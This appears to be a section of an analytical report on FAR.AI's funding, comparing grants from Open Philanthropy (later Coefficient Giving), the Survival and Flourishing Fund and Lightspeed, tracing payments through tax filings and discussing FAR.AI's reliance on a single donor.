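*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes more than 40 presentations in a single day, on subjects from security flaws to European regulation. Robustness had its own session there and at the Bay Area workshop, where Gleave spoke about whether larger models would solve the problem. Some event spending therefore also supported robustness research, which is another reason not to treat the research line in the tax return as an exact measure of research spending.

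FAR.AI also runs events for policymakers. *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025) reports that more than 150 people attended a two-day meeting in Washington that FAR.AI organised with three think tanks. In 2023 FAR.AI helped run the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West agreed on a joint statement with technical and policy recommendations.

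The joint statement is the most concrete result of any of these events. The evidence for the workshops' value is mostly attendance and the standing of the speakers, who have included senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its accounts of the Bay Area and Singapore workshops, FAR.AI says they strengthened the research community, but it gives no survey results and names no collaborations that began there. The doubling of attendance in 2025 shows that researchers want to come, but not whether newcomers then moved into safety research, which is what would justify spending almost $2 million a year on events.

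## How SFF money fitted alongside Open Philanthropy's

In 2023, SFF recommended more money for FAR.AI than Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy had committed more in 2022, and from 2024 its grants were so large that SFF's money became a small part of FAR.AI's budget.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's published grants to FAR.AI from August 2022 to September 2025 come to about $56 million, more than ten times SFF's total. A dash means the funder's description gives no period.

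| Awarded | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $463,693 | Language-model research led by Ethan Perez | 18 months |
| December 2022 | $625,000 | General support | – |
| December 2022 | about $50,000 | Inverse Scaling Prize | – |
| December 2022 | about $50,000 | Interpretability research led by Alex Tamkin | – |
| March 2023 | $280,000 | FAR.Labs | – |
| July 2023 | $460,000 | General support | – |
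| Late 2023 | $166,500 | Alignment workshop | – |
| January 2024 | $645,750 | Research projects mentored by Perez | – |
| April 2024 | $2,160,000 | General support | 3 years |
| April 2024 | $1,800,000 | Events and outreach | 2 years |
| 2024 | $1,700,000 | FAR.Labs | 3 years |
| June 2024 | $12,000,000 | Grants to other researchers | – |
| July 2024 | about $680,000 | Research projects mentored by Perez | – |
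| April 2025 | about $6.7 million | Field-building | – |
| September 2025 | $28,675,000 | Research expansion | 3 years |

The September 2025 grant was for more technical researchers, an internship and fellowship programme, and a new governance team, according to the funder's description as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*.

The second-largest grant, of $12 million, was for FAR.AI to regrant. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* describes it as support for FAR.AI's grantmaking in technical AI safety, and FAR.AI confirms in *Grantmaking* that the grant funds the programme. FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts, because it has little capacity to evaluate applications. One of the four projects it lists is about explaining the decisions of superhuman systems such as chess and Go programs. The other three are about attacks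 on AI systems or defences against them, so much of the regranted money may have gone to adversarial robustness.

About $1.8 million more went to projects that AI safety researcher Ethan Perez led or mentored. The two 2024 grants covered independent researchers' expenses, so FAR.AI was partly a host for this work. The first grant followed earlier support from October 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment (2022)*. FAR.AI did not exist then, so that support must have gone to another recipient. This is consistent with the theory that the Language Model Safety Fund was a forerunner of FAR.AI, or at least of Perez's projects, but does not confirm it.

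Some of the amounts changed after the awards. Open Philanthropy first listed the second 2024 grant for Perez's projects at $2,400,000, but Longterm Wiki's *General Support* lists it at $680,000. The lower figure is probably right, because Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, reported a payment of $676,180 to FAR.AI for 2025, according to *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of tax filings by the company Grantable. Funding for Tamkin's project also seems to have fallen, from the $100,000 that Open Philanthropy first published to about $50,000. The amount of the three-year general support grant changed in July 2025, but Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* doesn't give the original figure.

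### The reversal after 2023

The next table compares the two sources by year of award. It groups Lightspeed's grant to FAR.AI with SFF's recommendations and shows regranting money separately.

| Year | SFF and Lightspeed | Open Philanthropy, excluding regranting | Open Philanthropy, for regranting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.52 million | $1.19 million | none |
| 2023 | $3.97 million | $0.91 million | none |
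| 2024 | $0.38 million | $6.99 million | $12 million |
| 2025 | $0.92 million | $35.4 million | none |

In 2023, SFF and Lightspeed together recommended more than four times as much as Open Philanthropy. In 2024, Open Philanthropy committed 18 times as much as SFF, even excluding the regranting money. Open Philanthropy's 2023 total may be slightly too low, because it mentions support from August 2023 that matches no grant in the list. That support could be a missing grant or the July grant under a different date.

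Totals by year of award exaggerate the gap, because several of Open Philanthropy's grants were meant to cover more than one year. Its three 2024 grants with stated periods provide a combined $2.2 million or so a year, nearly six times SFF's 2024 recommendation. Its September 2025 grant provides about $9.6 million a year, more than FAR.AI spent in 2024. SFF's 2025 award comes to about a tenth of that annual amount if FAR.AI collected the whole matching pledge, and less if it didn't.

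Open Philanthropy's grants may have reduced SFF's awards to FAR.AI. SFF's evaluators consider the funding an applicant already has, and by the 2024 round FAR.AI had substantial reserves and large new grants from Open Philanthropy. An evaluator who admired FAR.AI's work could still have preferred to fund a group with fewer funding options. Nobody outside the round can tell how much of the fall in SFF's awards this explains.

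Open Philanthropy's money may also have helped FAR.AI claim SFF's matching money. If the September 2025 grant was eligible for the match, one year's share of it would be more than three times what FAR.AI had to raise to receive the full 2025 matching pledge.

### Tracing the payments

Tax filings show some of the money. Many large donors give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that holds a donor's money and pays it out on the donor's advice. For these gifts, the filings name the charity but usually not the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes uses others.

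Grantable lists payments to FAR.AI from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, and these closely match SFF's recommendations. Founders Pledge paid FAR.AI $524,000 in 2022, exactly what SFF recommended for late 2022. In 2023 it paid $1,147,000, which equals the $683,000 still due for FAR.Labs after the speculation grant plus the $464,000 on SFF's running list for late 2023. Its 2024 payment of $367,304 is slightly more than the $363,000 then due. At least $1.67 million of what SFF recommended therefore almost certainly reached FAR.AI through Founders Pledge.

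Most of the largest recommendation, $2,028,000 of general support in early 2023, seems to have come through the Future of Life Institute. SFF's running list names Tallinn as the source of the whole amount, but the Future of Life Institute published its own general-support grant of $1,858,000 to FAR.AI in July 2023, exactly what remained after the $170,000 speculation grant. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* also includes other organisations from the same SFF round, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, and marks the funds as allocated.

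The institute, not Tallinn, therefore very likely paid for most of SFF's largest award to FAR.AI. If so, Tallinn's share of SFF's $5,321,000 is at most $3,463,000, including the matching pledge. Counting Lightspeed's money, Tallinn would still have given FAR.AI more than twice as much in 2023 as Open Philanthropy did.

FAR.AI's tax returns show total income of $1.51 million in the last months of 2022. SFF's $524,000 was about 35% of that, and Open Philanthropy's $625,000 of general support was about 41%. The Open Philanthropy money appears to have reached FAR.AI through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose filings list an identical payment.

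FAR.AI's revenue then rose to $8.1 million in 2023, according to Lucidodata, another compiler of nonprofits' finances. That figure is consistent with the growth in FAR.AI's net assets that year. SFF and Lightspeed's recommendations equal almost half of that revenue, and Open Philanthropy's awards equal about 11%. These shares are approximate because some of the money may have arrived in a different year from the award.

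The rest is harder to assign. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid FAR.AI $4.19 million in 2023 and $6.02 million in 2024, but both SFF and Open Philanthropy have used it, so its name alone does not identify the donor. The donor is also unclear for the $14.4 million that National Philanthropic Trust, another host of donor-advised funds, reported for 2025. Open Philanthropy is the most likely source of a sum that large, but the filing does not confirm this.

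### General support and named purposes

About 80% of the money SFF recommended was general support, compared with about 6% of Open Philanthropy's. SFF recommended $4.26 million of general support over the whole period and Open Philanthropy $3.25 million, so SFF was the larger source of money that FAR.AI could spend as it chose, despite giving far less overall. This is true only if the Future of Life Institute's grant counts as SFF money, because Tallinn's part of the general support was only about $2.4 million.

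As its grants grew, Open Philanthropy gave more of its funding for specific purposes. General support made up about half of its awards in 2022 and 2023, but only 31% of the money for work at FAR.AI in 2024, and neither of the 2025 grants was for general support. For instance, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* grant provides two years of funding for "FAR Futures", a programme of events and outreach meant to build up AI safety research and governance.

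The September 2025 grant is for named purposes but still leaves FAR.AI a lot of freedom, because it covers research staff, training, governance and "related costs", which together make up much of what FAR.AI does. However, it would not obviously pay for an unplanned project outside those areas or a shortfall at the office. SFF's money could pay for either, which makes it more useful to FAR.AI than its size suggests.

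FAR.Labs is the clearest case of both funders paying for the same thing. Open Philanthropy gave $280,000 for the office in March 2023, the month it opened, and SFF's early 2023 round recommended $1,063,000. SFF provided almost four-fifths of the money the two funders earmarked for FAR.Labs that year.

Open Philanthropy then took over as the office's main named supporter, with the three-year grant of $1,700,000 that Good Ventures also records. That is about $567,000 a year, or half of what FAR.Labs cost in 2024. FAR.AI had to cover the other half with fees, general funds or other donations, and SFF's general support may have helped.

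The 2023 workshop is a weaker case. Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for a two-day event just before NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and FAR.AI held its New Orleans workshop that December. In the second half of 2023, Lightspeed gave $187,500 for the "Gleave Alignment Summit". If both grants were for the New Orleans workshop, they provided $354,000, or roughly $2,500 for each of the 140 or so attendees. That is believable for a two-day event if the organisers paid for some travel and hotels.

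But the Lightspeed money could have been for something else, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no date or place for the summit. The summit's name fits that year's International Dialogue on AI Safety at least as well as it fits a workshop. Counting the $187,500 as support for FAR.AI would raise the 2023 total from SFF and Lightspeed to $4.16 million, still between four and five times Open Philanthropy's total.

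### Dependence on one funder

In January 2026, FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving; SFF; Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt; Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank; and the AI Safety Fund, supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

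Coefficient Giving provided most of the money from the five supporters. The two grants it made in 2025, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, come to about $35.4 million, more than the $30 million in the headline. SFF's part was at most $919,000. FAR.AI does not say how much each supporter committed, but if the total was below $40 million, Coefficient Giving provided at least 88% of it. For its share to be as low as 80%, the other four would have had to commit almost $9 million between them, for a total of about $44 million, which FAR.AI would probably not have described as "over $30 million".

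FAR.AI's plans for the money also closely match Coefficient Giving's grants. It wants to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows a year, all of which match the stated purposes of the September 2025 grant. It also wants to expand its events, including by holding three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two, which matches the field-building grant from April.

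FAR.AI relies so heavily on Coefficient Giving that it will have to replace about $9.6 million a year or shrink if the funder does not renew its support when the three years end in 2028. SFF and Lightspeed's combined support peaked in 2023 at less than half that amount. Published awards can also end up much smaller, as the grant for Perez's projects did.

Dependence could also affect what FAR.AI studies. A charity that needs one donor to renew has a reason to choose work the donor likes and to avoid conclusions that might embarrass the donor. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a funder and the researchers it supports often already agree about what is important. Open Philanthropy's move away from general support makes the worry somewhat more serious, since more of the budget is now tied to purposes agreed with the funder in advance.

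FAR.AI says diversified funding helps it withstand changes in the funding environment and keep its research independent. It has donors beyond the five it named. Grantable lists, for example, $300,000 from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation in 2024 and $100,000 from the John and Daria Barry Foundation for 2025. But gifts of this size could not support FAR.AI at its planned scale. Grantable's count of 14 funders also overstates the variety, because two hosts of donor-advised funds account for about four-fifths of the payments.

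FAR.AI has a stronger answer to the concern that AI companies might influence its work. It says in *We are committed to transparency* that philanthropic funding protects its independence, and its 10% cap on income from for-profit AI developers also covers charities acting on their behalf. The policy doesn't limit money from a single philanthropist. Such a limit would be hard to meet without turning down most of the money on offer, but FAR.AI could at least publish each major funder's share of its income.

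The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round gave FAR.AI a second group of evaluators who could decide in its favour, but did little to reduce its dependence on one donor. About 88% of the money the fund recommended for FAR.AI in that round was from Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor.
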